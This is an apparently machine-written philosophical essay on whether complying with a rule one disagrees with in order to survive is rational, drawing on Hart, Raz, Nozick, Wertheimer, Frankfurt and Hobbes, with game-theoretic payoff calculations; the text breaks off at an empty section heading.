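# Whether It Is Rational to Comply with a Rule One Disagrees With in Order to Survive

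## What it means to comply with a rule one disagrees with

People often follow rules they think are mistaken, usually with little at stake. Whether they act rationally is a harder question when refusing could destroy them. The question belongs partly to the philosophy of law, which studies what reasons people have to obey, partly to moral philosophy, and partly to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Writers in these fields use "comply", "accept" and "rational" to mean different things, so much of the groundwork is defining terms.

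A robber points a gun at a bank teller and tells her to empty the drawer. A strong state tells a weak neighbour to pay tribute or face invasion, as Athens told the island of Melos in 416 BC. A regulator orders a small drug company to withdraw its only medicine or lose its licence, though the company's scientists think the medicine is safe.

In each case, whoever refuses may not survive. But the robber claims no right to the money, and nobody thinks the teller owes it to him. The regulator claims a right to decide, and the company may owe it obedience even if refusal carried no penalty. The strong state falls somewhere between the two, depending on whether it backs its demand with a treaty or only with naval force.

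### Complying, obeying, accepting and agreeing

To comply with a rule is to do what it requires, for whatever reason. Perry (2012) uses the word this way in *Rules, Reasons, and Acceptance*, and the practical advantage is that an outsider can check compliance by watching. Obedience also requires a particular motive. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003), held that to obey is to do what someone tells you "because he tells you to do it". An obedient person treats the instruction as a content-independent reason, meaning a reason that comes from the fact that someone issued the directive and not from the merits of what it requires. That reason must carry some weight but need not be conclusive.

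According to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, people accept a rule when they treat it as a standard for their own conduct and as a ground for criticising anyone who departs from it, themselves included. Hart contrasted them with people who follow the rule only because they expect trouble otherwise. These people would say "I was obliged to do it", but not "I had an obligation". As Perry reports Hart's account, people accept rules out of long-term self-interest, habit or a wish to do as others do, and some accept a rule while seeing that it is morally objectionable. Agreeing with a rule, by contrast, means believing that it is right.

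Suppose a regulator orders five pharmacies to stop selling a medicine. The first owner had already cleared it from the shelf because it sold badly, so she complies without having read the order. The second clears it to avoid a fine. The third obeys the regulator: he clears it because the regulator said so, and would have done the same for any other medicine it named. The fourth has read the data and thinks the medicine is harmless, but she accepts the rule without agreeing with it. She makes the withdrawal shop policy, searches the storeroom and scolds an assistant who sells a leftover bottle. The fifth agrees with the order because he is convinced that the medicine is dangerous, but he does not comply, because he needs the sales to pay his rent.

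Four of these shops would look alike to an inspector who checked only the shelves. They differ once the inspections stop, when the owner who feared a fine restocks. He had complied for what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* calls prudential reasons, which it distinguishes from any duty to do what the law requires because the law requires it. Pressure alone does not create such a duty, even when the pressure is general and sensible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on legal obligation points out against Hart's early theory, a mugging victim has no obligation to hand over his wallet, even if his friends and the police all urge him to.

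Obedience and acceptance overlap a good deal, but someone can accept a rule that nobody issued without obeying anyone. An example is the rule that mourners should wear black at funerals.

The difference between accepting and agreeing matters more for threats. Perry argues, drawing on work in the philosophy of action, that people can accept a proposition at will and for practical reasons, and can do so in one setting but not in another. For example, shop assistants accept during opening hours that the customer is always right, but tell one another after closing that customers were wrong. People cannot simply decide to believe something, such as that it will rain tomorrow. At most, they can do what Pascal recommended to religious doubters, which was to act as believers do and wait for belief to follow. A threat can therefore give someone a reason to comply, and perhaps a reason to accept, but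 it cannot immediately produce agreement, so people who must agree in order to survive can only pretend to agree or try Pascal's method.

### Three kinds of disagreement

The drug company might object that the order to withdraw the medicine will bankrupt it, that the medicine is safe and so withdrawing it will protect nobody, or that some patients have no other treatment and will die. These objections can all be true at once, but they call for different answers.

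The company could agree that the withdrawal is good policy and still complain that its own share of the burden would bankrupt it. Joseph Raz, whose theory of authority has shaped most later work on the subject, held that an obligation excludes some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh, typically those of convenience and ordinary preference. If the order binds the company, inconvenience is not a reason to refuse, but it is not obvious that the obligation also excludes ruin as a reason. The robber's demand creates no obligation, so the teller can weigh the bank's money directly against her life.

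Someone who objects that the medicine is safe is claiming that the rule fails at its own aim. This is a disagreement about facts, and the answer depends on who is more likely to be right and on what the rule is for. In Perry's example, a person who cannot reliably tell a black widow from its harmless lookalikes does well to avoid every spider with red markings. Most of these spiders are harmless, so following the rule usually achieves nothing. But a more exact rule, with conditions about colour, size and the shape of the marking, creates more chances for a deadly mistake. Even if someone is right that a rule gives the wrong result today, they may be wrong to conclude that a different rule would be better.

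The company faces the same difficulty. Showing that this one medicine is safe would not show that the regulator should let manufacturers judge their own products. Raz added that an authority helps people only if they can tell what it has decided without reopening the question it was meant to settle. Critics find this too rigid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, some say instead that a directive creates a presumption against acting on contrary reasons, which can give way when a person is in a good enough position to know better.

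Neither reply addresses the patients who will die. The company's ability to afford the withdrawal does not help them, and the regulator's expertise in chemistry does not settle whether it may sacrifice them. Even on Raz's theory, an obligation excludes only some of the reasons against complying. John Rawls went further, holding that going along with clearly unjust institutions, or even consenting to them, creates no obligation. The most important difference is who is harmed. A rule that is merely too burdensome harms the person who complies, whereas someone who complies with a rule that requires a wrong survives by harming somebody else.

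In practice people mix these complaints, sometimes out of self-interest. A company facing bankruptcy has a strong motive to conclude that its medicine is safe and that patients badly need it, though both claims may still be true. A fair test is to ask which objections the company would still raise if withdrawing the medicine cost it nothing.

### Two senses of "rational"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) explains that "What would it be rational to do?" is ambiguous. It can mean either which action fits the person's own ends and beliefs, or what the person has most reason to do. In the second sense, moral reasons may count whether or not the person cares about them.

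The two standards can conflict over the same act of compliance. Suppose an occupying army orders a town clerk to list residents for deportation to their deaths, and will shoot him if he refuses. He wants above all to live and believes that only writing the list will save him, so writing it serves his ends. Many people will think that he still has most reason to refuse, because the residents' lives count even if he has no desire to save them. Some would excuse him, but that doesn't imply that he did what he had most reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses a starker example, a madman who wants nuclear war more than anything and knows which button will start it. Pressing the button coheres with everything he wants, so he ought to press it if all reasons come from desires. If reasons come instead from what is actually valuable, presumably he ought not to.

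Stephen Darwall argued that adopting an end does not always give a person a reason to take the means. *Structural Rationality* (2023), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells his example. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires using a cleaver, but does not intend to use one. Jo is irrational, but if that were because Jo had a strong reason to use the cleaver, anyone could create reasons for murder just by deciding to commit one. Darwall concluded that Jo is irrational only in holding an incoherent combination of attitudes, which Jo can fix by dropping the plan.

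A person who intends to survive and believes that only compliance will secure her survival, but does not intend to comply, is incoherent in the same way as Jo. She can resolve this by complying or by no longer pursuing survival if it requires compliance. Either would make her coherent, so an argument for compliance has to rest on what survival is worth.

Philosophers disagree about how deep this distinction goes. Some use "rational" only for coherence and speak of "reasons" for the rest, though this may be largely a dispute over labels. Others hold that practical rationality consists only in taking the means to one's ends. Way (2012) observes in *Rationality, instrumental* that this view suggests it is not always rational to be moral.

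A person's own ends need not be selfish. A mother can prefer dying to letting her child die, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* counts that preference as fitting the theory as well as any other. If the clerk cared most about his neighbours, refusing would serve his ends too. Either sense of "rational" can also allow for what the person does not know. If the robber's gun is a toy but the teller has no way of knowing, she is not irrational to empty the drawer.

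### Payoffs, expected value and credible threats

Game theorists use a narrow, technical version of the first sense. Their "players" can be people, firms or countries, and a player's payoff from an outcome is a number that represents how highly the player ranks it, not a sum of money. Players have payoffs even if their preferences are immoral, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* states that "economic rationality" is not a term of moral praise.

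The weak state and its strong neighbour might have these payoffs:

| Outcome | Weak state | Strong state |
|---|---|---|
| Weak state pays the tribute | 6 | 5 |
| Weak state refuses, strong state invades | 0 | 2 |
| Weak state refuses, strong state backs down | 10 | 3 |

Paying gives the weak state 6 for certain. Refusing is a gamble, usually assessed by its expected value, which philosophers generally call expected utility. This is the sum of each possible outcome's payoff multiplied by its probability. If *p* is the probability of invasion, refusing is worth (1 − *p*) × 10 + *p* × 0, or 10(1 − *p*). If the chance of invasion is one in four, refusing is worth 7.5, so the weak state does better to refuse. If the chance is even, refusing is worth 5, so the state does better to pay. The two options are worth the same when *p* = 0.4.

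The size of the numbers matters here as well as their order. Suppose the weak state rates invasion at −90 instead of 0. It still ranks the three outcomes as before, but refusing is now worth 10 − 100*p*, so paying is the better choice whenever *p* is above 0.04. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on how bad destruction is, which has to be judged before the calculation can be done.

Game theory can help estimate how likely a threat is to be carried out. A threat is credible when its target has good reason to believe that the threatener would carry it out. Game theorists test this by backward induction, which means reasoning backwards from the last choice. Suppose a strong state threatens to invade a weak state unless it complies with a demand. If the weak state refuses, the strong state must choose between invading, which is worth 2 to it, and backing down, which is worth 3, so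 it will back down. A weak state that knows this can refuse and receive a payoff of 10.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, explained why threats are prone to this weakness. A threat is meant to prevent an act, so once the act has happened, the threatener no longer has an incentive to carry out the threat. Threateners therefore try to bind themselves in advance by staking their reputation and leaving themselves as little discretion as possible. Suppose the strong state announces in front of all its other tributaries that it will invade unless the weak state pays. If it then backs down, the others may stop paying too, so backing down is now worth only 1 to it, while invading is worth 2. The threat is therefore credible, and the weak state should pay if it cares only about these payoffs. When the weak state cannot tell whether the strong state would carry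 out its threat, *p* is the weak state's estimate of the probability that it would.

The same reasoning applies, though less exactly, to the other two cases. A robber who shoots the teller adds a murder charge to a robbery, so a calm robber might well not shoot. But the teller cannot be sure the robber is calm, and since refusing would risk her life to protect the bank's money, even a very small *p* is enough to make complying rational. The regulator's threat is more believable if the statute makes revocation automatic than if an official has to decide, after the refusal, whether to close a company and put its staff out of work.

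This arithmetic doesn't show whether the strong state had any right to the tribute, or whether it will demand more next year. We need to answer several other questions before we can say when complying is rational. What makes a demand coercive, given that a robber and a regulator both attach a penalty to refusal? How much is survival worth, and does a state or a company have the same claim to it as a person? When does authority give someone a reason to follow a rule he thinks mistaken, apart from any penalty? If the weak state signs a treaty to save itself, must it keep the treaty after the ships have gone? When does paying once invite a larger demand? What must no one do, even to survive, and does it help to comply under protest? Why might a company resist a rule that binds it alone but welcome the same rule if it also binds its competitors? AI developers have recently faced several of these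 questions at once, over demands they opposed, and we can test the answers against their conduct.

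## What makes a demand coercive

The robber and the drug regulator both attach a penalty to refusal. Philosophers trying to distinguish them usually start from Robert Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion". Nozick looked for conditions that every case of coercion meets and nothing else does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion* simplifies his list to six conditions, and the robber who tells the bank teller to empty her drawer meets them all.

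1. The coercer aims to stop the target from doing something. The robber wants to stop the teller from keeping the drawer shut. A customer whose gun slips out of his coat may frighten her just as much, but he isn't coercing her.
2. The coercer communicates with the target. The robber speaks, though pointing the gun would do. A thief who empties the drawer while the teller is at lunch tells her nothing.
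3. The message is that if the target does the thing, the coercer will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive than not doing it. The robber will shoot if the drawer stays shut. A bystander who tells the teller this is only warning her, because he won't be the one who shoots.
4. The target finds the message credible. The teller believes the robber, but she wouldn't believe a child with a water pistol.
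5. The target does not do the thing. If the teller ducks behind the counter instead of opening the drawer, the robber has only attempted to coerce her.
6. Part of the target's reason is to make the threatened consequence less likely. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a victim who thinks the gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity. The robber has not coerced that victim.

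Nozick's full list of conditions also requires that defying the threat would leave the target worse off. This is meant to exclude remarks such as "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off." *Coercion* (2026), an ethics course handout on Nozick's article, explains that the target may well fall silent, but only because talking has become pointless, and that carrying out the threat would not harm him.

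Some philosophers reject the fifth condition because whether a threat works may depend only on the target's mood. Others object that Nozick left out physical force, such as imprisonment or forced medical treatment. But someone the police carry out of a building has not complied with anything, so threats are the cases that matter for compliance.

The regulator meets the six conditions, as the robber does. It wants the medicine off the market and says so, the company believes the regulator will otherwise revoke its licence, and the company withdraws the medicine to keep the licence. A bookseller also seems to meet the conditions. Scott Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, imagines selling a first edition of Mill's *On Liberty* to someone who badly wants it. In a sense, the seller demands a high price and threatens to keep the book if the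 buyer won't pay. Hardly anyone would call this coercion, so Nozick needed a way to tell threats from offers.

### Threats, offers and baselines

Nozick compared each proposal with a baseline, the situation the recipient would otherwise be in. If refusing would leave the recipient worse off than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. Otherwise it is an offer. A teller who refuses the robber gets shot, whereas on a normal day she goes home unharmed. A buyer who refuses the bookseller's price still lacks the book, as he did before. The same wording can express either a threat or an offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a pharmaceutical company offering a cure could also propose "your money or your life".

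Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and his best-known example shows that this phrase has two meanings. A slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave can expect, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because the owner should not be beating him at all. Nozick resolved this by using whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the owner is threatening him.

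This gives the right answer about the slave, but it is odd that his preferences matter only when the two baselines differ. Michael Gorr proposed that the recipient's preferences should determine the answer in every case. An electricity company that cuts off customers who don't pay would then seem to coerce them, since they would rather have free electricity.

Harry Frankfurt had a different objection to using the expected course of events. When a merchant raises his prices, his regular customers are worse off than they expected to be, but he has only made them a poorer offer. *Coercion* (2026), a handout on Frankfurt from the same ethics course, describes his alternative, which is to ask what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. By this test, the robber is making a threat because the teller would be safe without him, while the merchant is still making an offer because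 his customers could buy nothing from him if he were not there.

Frankfurt made an exception for a proposer who has someone in his power. Suppose an addict will suffer badly without a drug and can get it from only one supplier, who will sell it only if the addict beats somebody up. Frankfurt counted this as a threat, even though the supplier only proposes to withhold a benefit, because the addict depends on the supplier, needs the drug, and the supplier demands something improper in return.

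Whether a penalty for refusing a demand is improper is a moral question. Alan Wertheimer made such questions central to his theory in *Coercion* (1987), the usual starting point for later work. On his account, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which usually means that the proposer would violate her rights. The threat coerces her only if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. Someone who threatens to trample a neighbour's flowers unless he commits a murder threatens to violate his rights, but does not coerce him, because the neighbour could reasonably refuse.

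Garnett (2018), in *Coercion*, adapts two of Wertheimer's cases to show why this approach is attractive. A private pharmacist offers to make up an urgently needed medicine for a reasonable price of $50. A corrupt public pharmacist, whose job is to dispense the same medicine free, refuses to hand it over without a $50 kickback. Both patients pay because they have little choice. Yet only the corrupt pharmacist's patient seems entitled to his money back, and the obvious explanation is that he already had a right to the medicine.

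A moral baseline gives stranger results when the threat is lawful. If a government introduces a fair penalty for drunk driving, a driver who stays sober only to avoid it has no right to drive drunk with impunity. On Wertheimer's account, the government is therefore not coercing him, though many people would say it is. Garnett responds that we have two concepts of coercion. The moral concept works when we want to know whether someone acted wrongly, whether to blame the target, or whether a contract binds. The other concerns being subject to someone else's will, which can make a person's life go worse even if nobody violates his rights.

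### The coercer's power

Anderson thinks that most accounts of coercion pay too much attention to the target's situation and too little to what the coercer can do. He begins with Schelling's point that a coercer seldom gains by carrying out a threat after the target refuses. Threats often work anyway, which Anderson attributes to the difference in power between coercer and target. When a coercer can do terrible harm and lose little by it, the target would be unwise to bet that he will stay perfectly rational after a refusal. Robbers can bluff with replica guns because other robbers carry real ones, but if too many bluffed, tellers would stop believing them.

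On this account, coercing someone means using such power, typically the ability to use force, to constrain what she does. A police officer who orders the robber to drop his gun or be shot is coercing him, and is probably right to do so. Anderson argues that we need a concept that covers both the officer and the robber. Governments stop private groups from forcing even admirable rules on people, and the best explanation is that they object to the method.

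The drawback of this approach is that calling something coercive no longer implies that it is wrong. Kiener reports that defenders of non-moral accounts often admit they need a further value judgement to explain when coercion invalidates consent or reduces blame. Anderson's account also fits threats involving guns better than threats involving licences. He accepts that economic power can be coercive but says little about how.

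### A licence to sell

Suppose a government announces that from January only licensed firms may sell radios in its market, and that any firm can get a licence by passing a safety test. Customs officers and police will seize unlicensed stock. A local firm has sold radios there for ten years without a test. Another firm is foreign, and the government has barred all foreign firms until now. Is the government threatening these firms or making them an offer?

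| Baseline | Local firm | Foreign firm |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm could expect before the announcement | Threat: it expected to go on selling | Offer: it expected to stay shut out |
| What the firm is entitled to, if anyone may sell freely | Threat | Threat |
| What the firm is entitled to, if nobody may sell untested radios | Not a threat | Not a threat |
| What would happen if the government left the market alone | Threat | Threat |
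| What would happen if there were no government | Possibly an offer | Possibly an offer |

If we judge a demand against the expected course of events, the same rule is a threat to one of the two firms and an offer to the other, and a threat can become an offer over time. After twenty years of licensing, every local firm will expect to need a licence, so the demand will count as an offer merely because it has lasted. This is hard to believe, for the same reason that a slave owner cannot make beatings acceptable by repeating them.

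A moral baseline avoids this, but to apply it we need to know whether firms have a right to sell untested radios, which is probably what the firms and the government are arguing about. If firms have no such right, the rule is not coercive. But an official who demanded a bribe before licensing a firm that had passed the test would be acting coercively, like the corrupt pharmacist.

Frankfurt's question has two answers here because it isn't clear how much of the government's activity to imagine away. Both firms could sell freely if only the licensing rule were gone, but they might have no market worth entering if there were no government at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications for theories of coercion* observes that merchants and customers can trade because the law stops them from taking each other's goods.

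David Zimmerman argued that even an offer can be coercive if the proposer is keeping the recipient from something better, as when an employer offers starvation wages to people on an island while stopping them from building boats. The foreign firm could make the same argument about a government that first shut it out and now wants to test its radios. But according to *Coercive Wage Offers*, the legal philosopher Larry Alexander objected that employers could always give all their capital to their workers, and that by declining to do so they "prevent" the workers from being better off, which would make every wage offer coercive. By the same reasoning, every licence condition would be coercive, since the government could always waive it.

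Wertheimer's second test may give different results for the two firms even if both have a right to sell. The local firm has no other customers and will close without a licence. If the foreign firm earns most of its money elsewhere, it can reasonably leave the market. On Anderson's account, the government is coercing both firms because it can seize their stock, regardless of what they were entitled to or expected.

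We therefore need to know why someone is asking whether the rule is coercive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer allowed several baselines and thought that the right one depends on what is at issue. If the local firm wants compensation, the relevant question is whether it had a right to keep selling. If its managers want to predict their sales, they should use the expected course of events as the baseline. They can't use either baseline to decide whether to take the test.

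### Acting from fear

It makes sense to ask whether giving in to coercion is rational only if giving in is a choice. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle discussed a man who does something shameful because a tyrant holds his parents and children, alongside a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. No captain would do this in calm weather, but any sensible one does it to save himself and his crew. Aristotle called such acts mixed, but thought them closer to voluntary than to involuntary, because the captain moves his own limbs and chooses the act at the time he performs it.

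In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes used the cargo example with fewer reservations. He wrote that a man who throws his goods into the sea for fear the ship will sink does so willingly, and could refuse if he wanted to. Hobbes thought the same of someone who pays a debt only for fear of prison, and held that even promises made from fear can bind.

If Aristotle and Hobbes are right, a bank teller who opens the drawer because a robber threatens her life does so voluntarily. She also acts rationally if she values her life more than the bank's money. Frankfurt would say that she acts under duress but is not coerced, because she judged that opening the drawer was the sensible thing to do. He reserved "coercion" for threats that arouse a desire the victim cannot control. For example, a man might be so terrified of bees that he obeys a demand to avoid being stung, even if he thinks the sting would be the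 better choice. Few other philosophers accept this restriction, which implies that many successful robbers do not coerce their victims.

Acting voluntarily in Hobbes's sense does not make someone fully responsible for what follows. The captain chose to throw the cargo away, but its owners can hardly treat him like a vandal. Philosophers and lawyers usually distinguish between an excuse and a justification. Someone has an excuse if, for example, terror destroyed her ability to choose, or if she did not intend the harm. She has a justification if what she did was permissible in the circumstances. Since many people respond to threats deliberately, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that most of them will need a justification.

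How much a threat can justify depends on what the target does to avoid it. In Kiener's example, a threat to break someone's window may wrongfully interfere with him, but it would not reduce his blame for killing a person to save the window. A threat can also invalidate consent that the target had good reason to give. The standard case in David Enoch's *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (2024) is a man who agrees to pay money to avoid a beating. His consent is not valid, even though paying may have been his best option.

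Frankfurt thought that it makes no difference to a person's freedom whether a danger comes from nature or from another person. A traveller may avoid a path because someone is threatening to start an avalanche, or because he can see that the snow is about to fall. Either way, he does it to save his life. This seems right about the moment of choice, but people who make threats respond to how their targets behave. A robber can pick his victims and come back, whereas a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm does not make the next storm more likely. If we readily excuse whatever people do under threat, they will give in more often, and others will have more reason to threaten them.

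### Being obliged and having an obligation

So far, all the teller's reasons for opening the drawer come from the gun. The drug company may have another reason to do what the regulator says, and Hart's distinction between being obliged and having an obligation helps to separate the two kinds of reason. Hughes (2013), in *Law and the Entitlement to Coerce*, names Hobbes, Locke and the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin as thinkers who believed that law requires a coercive sanction. Hart thought Austin's version, in which laws are a sovereign's orders backed by threats, made the law look like a gunman on a larger scale.

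In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart agreed that a gunman's victim "was obliged" to hand over his money. The statement is mainly about the victim's beliefs and motives. He expected serious harm if he refused, and he paid to avoid it. The statement would not be true if the gunman had only threatened to pinch him, and it normally implies that the victim did pay. A statement that someone has an obligation differs on each point. A drafted man has an obligation to report for duty even if he is certain that nobody will ever catch him, and he still has it if he stays at home.

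The drug company can be both obliged to comply by the threat to its licence and under an obligation to comply if the regulator has a right to decide. When a company's managers say "we had no choice", they may be referring only to the penalty.

In *Reason-Giving and the Law*, Enoch offers an explanation of how a gunman can give his victim a reason to act without having authority or creating an obligation. When a grocer raises the price of milk, she gives her customers a reason to buy less of it. She does not need any right to direct their shopping, because they already had a general reason to save money and the higher price makes that reason apply to milk. Enoch calls this triggering a reason. In another of his examples, which involves a sanction, a university makes uncollegial behaviour a ground for denying tenure (a permanent post). This gives lecturers who already want tenure a reason to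 be helpful.

Threats appear to work by triggering a reason the person already has. A bank teller had a reason to stay alive before a robber walked in. By pointing a gun at her, he made opening the drawer the way to do it. Her reason to open it is real, even though he had no right to create the situation, but it is only as strong as the reason he triggered. A threat to close a shop gives its owner a strong reason to comply if she depends on it for her living, but a very weak one if she was going to retire next week.

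Enoch contrasts this with a request to a colleague to read a draft. The request itself gives the colleague a reason to read it, and this seems to involve more than a change in circumstances. Enoch suggests that it may still be a special kind of triggering, distinguished partly by the intentions of the person who asks. Whether a regulator's order can give a company a reason in this more direct way is a question about authority. A threat can make compliance rational without giving a reason of that kind.

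### Whether the concept is any use

Wright (2022), in *How to Do Away with Coercion in the Law*, argues that courts should stop relying on the concept of coercion, because they have no reasonably definite idea of what it is and looking for one distracts them from what matters. In Nevada, a threat to use force against a telephone can amount to the crime of coercion. A defendant who pleads coercion as a defence usually has to show a threat of death or serious injury. For a reduced sentence, a threat of substantial damage to property may be enough, but even severe financial hardship is not. Wright finds no obvious explanation for these differences. They matter for anyone who complies in order to survive financially, since a business owner who broke the law to avoid bankruptcy would not qualify for a reduced sentence on this ground.

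Wright also discusses a man who said a gang leader had threatened to kill several of his close relatives unless he robbed banks to pay a drug debt. The court said he could claim a coercion defence only if he had no alternative to committing the crime. Wright asks why courts do not compare the seriousness of the crime with the seriousness of the threatened harm. Driving a car with marijuana in it to save a relative's life seems very different from committing murder for the same reason.

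These examples show that "coercion" has different meanings in different parts of the law, but the word may still be useful. Mitchell Berman, as Kiener reports, denies that there is a single conception of coercion and thinks we should say whether we are asking about wrongful interference, blame or consent. Someone who does this will often find that they can answer most of the question using the terms "threat", "rights" and "reasonable alternative". Wright is probably correct that a court could decide many cases in those terms alone. But the court would still have to decide whether the person who made the threat was justified and how far to hold the target responsible.

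A target deciding whether to comply needs to know more than whether the demand is coercive. Suppose a gangster and a tax office each order a shopkeeper to pay $1,000 by Friday or lose her shop, and each is certain to carry out the threat. The gangster has no right to the money, and few people would blame her for paying him, while the tax office may be fully entitled to it. Paying either one would save the shop on Friday. She might still rationally refuse the gangster if she expects him to come back for more, or if she would rather lose the shop than pay for his next gun. With either demand, she has to decide how much keeping the shop is worth to her.

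## Survival as a reason to comply

People who give in to a threat usually have some version of this argument in mind:

1. I can pursue my ends only if I survive.
2. Refusing threatens my survival.
3. Complying leaves enough of my ends within reach.
4. So I should comply.

Suppose a government orders the editor of a town's only independent newspaper to submit every page to a censor or lose her printing licence. She thinks censorship is wrong, but if she complies, the paper could still report on the hospital and the price of bread instead of closing. This argument for complying treats survival as a means, so it can persuade people with very different ends. It relies on the principle that people should adopt what they see as the necessary means to their most important ends. Hobbes assumed this principle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*.

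Any of the premises can be false. The first is false for a mother who would rather die than let her child die. The government may be bluffing, or the censor may allow only weather reports and ministers' speeches, leaving the editor with a newspaper that no longer serves her purpose. Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because "threatens" and "enough" are vague. A one in fifty chance of closure threatens the newspaper's survival, but few editors would accept a censor to avoid that risk.

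### Comparing compliance with refusal

To do better, we need to compare the two options. Let *C* be the value of continuing under the rule, *k* the cost of the compliance itself, *R* the value of continuing unconstrained, *q* the chance of surviving refusal, and *D* the value of what happens if refusal ends in destruction. Complying is worth *C* − *k*. Refusing is worth *R* with probability *q* and *D* otherwise. So it is rational to comply if

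*C* − *k* > *qR* + (1 − *q*)*D*

Suppose the editor values an uncensored newspaper at 100 and a censored one at 70. If she complies, she would also lose 10 straight away, because she would have to sack a columnist the censor hates. If closure would leave nothing she values, *D* is 0. Complying is then worth 60 and refusing is worth 100*q*, so she should comply if her chance of surviving refusal is below 0.6. The weak state deciding whether to pay tribute faced the same kind of calculation.

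Now suppose that if the newspaper closed, its staff would start a smaller one across the border and smuggle copies in. The editor values this outcome at 40. Refusing is now worth 100*q* + 40(1 − *q*), or 40 + 60*q*, so she should comply only if *q* is below one third. She has less to lose by refusing, although the government is as strong as before and she dislikes the censor no more than she did.

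In general, as long as *R* is greater than *D*, the tipping point is (*C* − *k* − *D*) / (*R* − *D*). With the editor's other numbers unchanged, it moves like this:

| What happens if the newspaper closes | *D* | Comply if the chance of surviving refusal is below |
|---|---|---|
| The government also jails the staff | −100 | 0.8 |
| Nothing replaces it | 0 | 0.6 |
| A like-minded but weaker successor carries on | 40 | 0.33 |
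| A successor does as much good as she could by complying | 60 | Never comply |

The value of *C* depends partly on how likely the editor thinks the government is to lift the censorship. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that it will do so soon, which would make the newspaper worth 100 again, and a 0.6 chance that it won't, which would leave the newspaper worth 50. Then *C* is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50, or 70. If the editor thought the censorship was permanent, *C* would be 50, and with *D* at 0 she should comply only if *q* was below 0.4. A frightened editor has a motive to believe that the rule is temporary, and officials have a motive to tell her so. *C* should also be lower if giving in makes further demands likely.

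*R* can also be misleading. A newspaper that refuses to comply may survive with half its staff in hiding, in which case 100 is too high.

Nobody can measure these things to the nearest ten, but the formula helps show where people disagree. For example, two editors who hate the censor equally may decide differently only because one expects a successor and the other doesn't. The formula also works only if a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm, which is doubtful if there are acts that no threat can justify.

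### Hobbes's right of nature

In *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defined the right of nature as each person's liberty to use his own power to preserve his own life, by whatever means he judges best. He defined a law of nature as a rule, discovered by reasoning, that forbids a person to do anything that destroys his life or removes the means of preserving it. A right leaves a person free to act or not, whereas a law binds him to one or the other, so Hobbes thought that reason forbids people to throw their lives away as well as permitting them to do what they need to do to stay alive.

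Where there is no government, this right extends to everything, even to other people's bodies, because anything might help someone to survive. The result is a war in which nobody is safe. It is therefore rational to seek peace wherever there is some hope of it, and to give up the right to everything if others will do the same. But Hobbes thought nobody could give up the right to resist being killed.

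Hobbes argued that people give up rights voluntarily, and that whatever someone does voluntarily, he does for some good to himself. Nobody could gain anything by giving up the right to resist his killers, so if a man seems to have given it up, we should conclude that he did not understand how others would take his words. Hobbes said the same about the right to resist wounds and imprisonment, partly because a man who is attacked can't tell whether his attackers mean to kill him. A man can agree that others may kill him if he breaks his word, but he can't bind himself not to resist them when they come. He will prefer the danger of dying in a struggle to the certainty of dying without one, since "man by nature chooseth the lesser evill". As evidence, Hobbes noted that states use armed guards to take criminals to execution, even though the criminals had consented to the law.

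The formula gives the same answer. Complying is worth no more than *D* if it means certain death, and refusing is worth more than *D* if the person might survive and would find life worth living. So survival is a reason to comply only when complying is safer. Elsewhere in Hobbes's *Leviathan*, a subject may disobey an order to kill or maim himself, or to go without food, air or medicine, even if the sovereign has justly condemned him. But a captive may accept an enemy's offer of life and liberty in return for obedience, because he has no other way to save himself. Members of a group too weak to defend itself may also submit, just as a squad of soldiers may throw down their arms when an army surprises them.

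Bishop Bramhall, a contemporary critic of Hobbes, called *Leviathan* a "Rebell's Catechism", and some modern scholars agree that Hobbes left subjects to decide for themselves whether obedience is worth it. Sheridan (2011), in *Resisting the Scaffold*, argues that the right of self-preservation is much narrower, and lets subjects judge threats to their own safety but not whether a law is good for the peace and security of the state. If she is correct, nobody can appeal to self-preservation against a law merely because he thinks it foolish. Hobbes's denial that anyone may resist the state to defend another person, even an innocent one, supports her reading. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that he seemed to allow resistance when a subject's family or honour is at stake, and it is hard to see why honour would matter if the right protected only survival.

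Hobbes did not always put life first either. He thought a man who runs from battle out of fear is a coward but does no injustice, and that a man ordered to fight may often send a substitute. But he also thought that anyone who enlists must fight, and that everyone who can bear arms must do so when the state needs all its citizens to defend it.

I​n my view his weakest premise is that people always act for some good to themselves.

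Suppose a condemned man promises to go quietly if the guards will spare his brother, and he seems to understand and mean what he says. The guards should still bring weapons, because most people want very strongly to live. Hobbes needed only that assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, most scholars now reject the older reading that he thought people only ever act in their own interest. The assumption does not show that everyone who would rather die than comply is irrational. Hobbes himself wrote that people give up rights to secure their lives and the means of "so preserving life, as not to be weary of it", so he had more than bare survival in mind.

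### The Melian Dialogue

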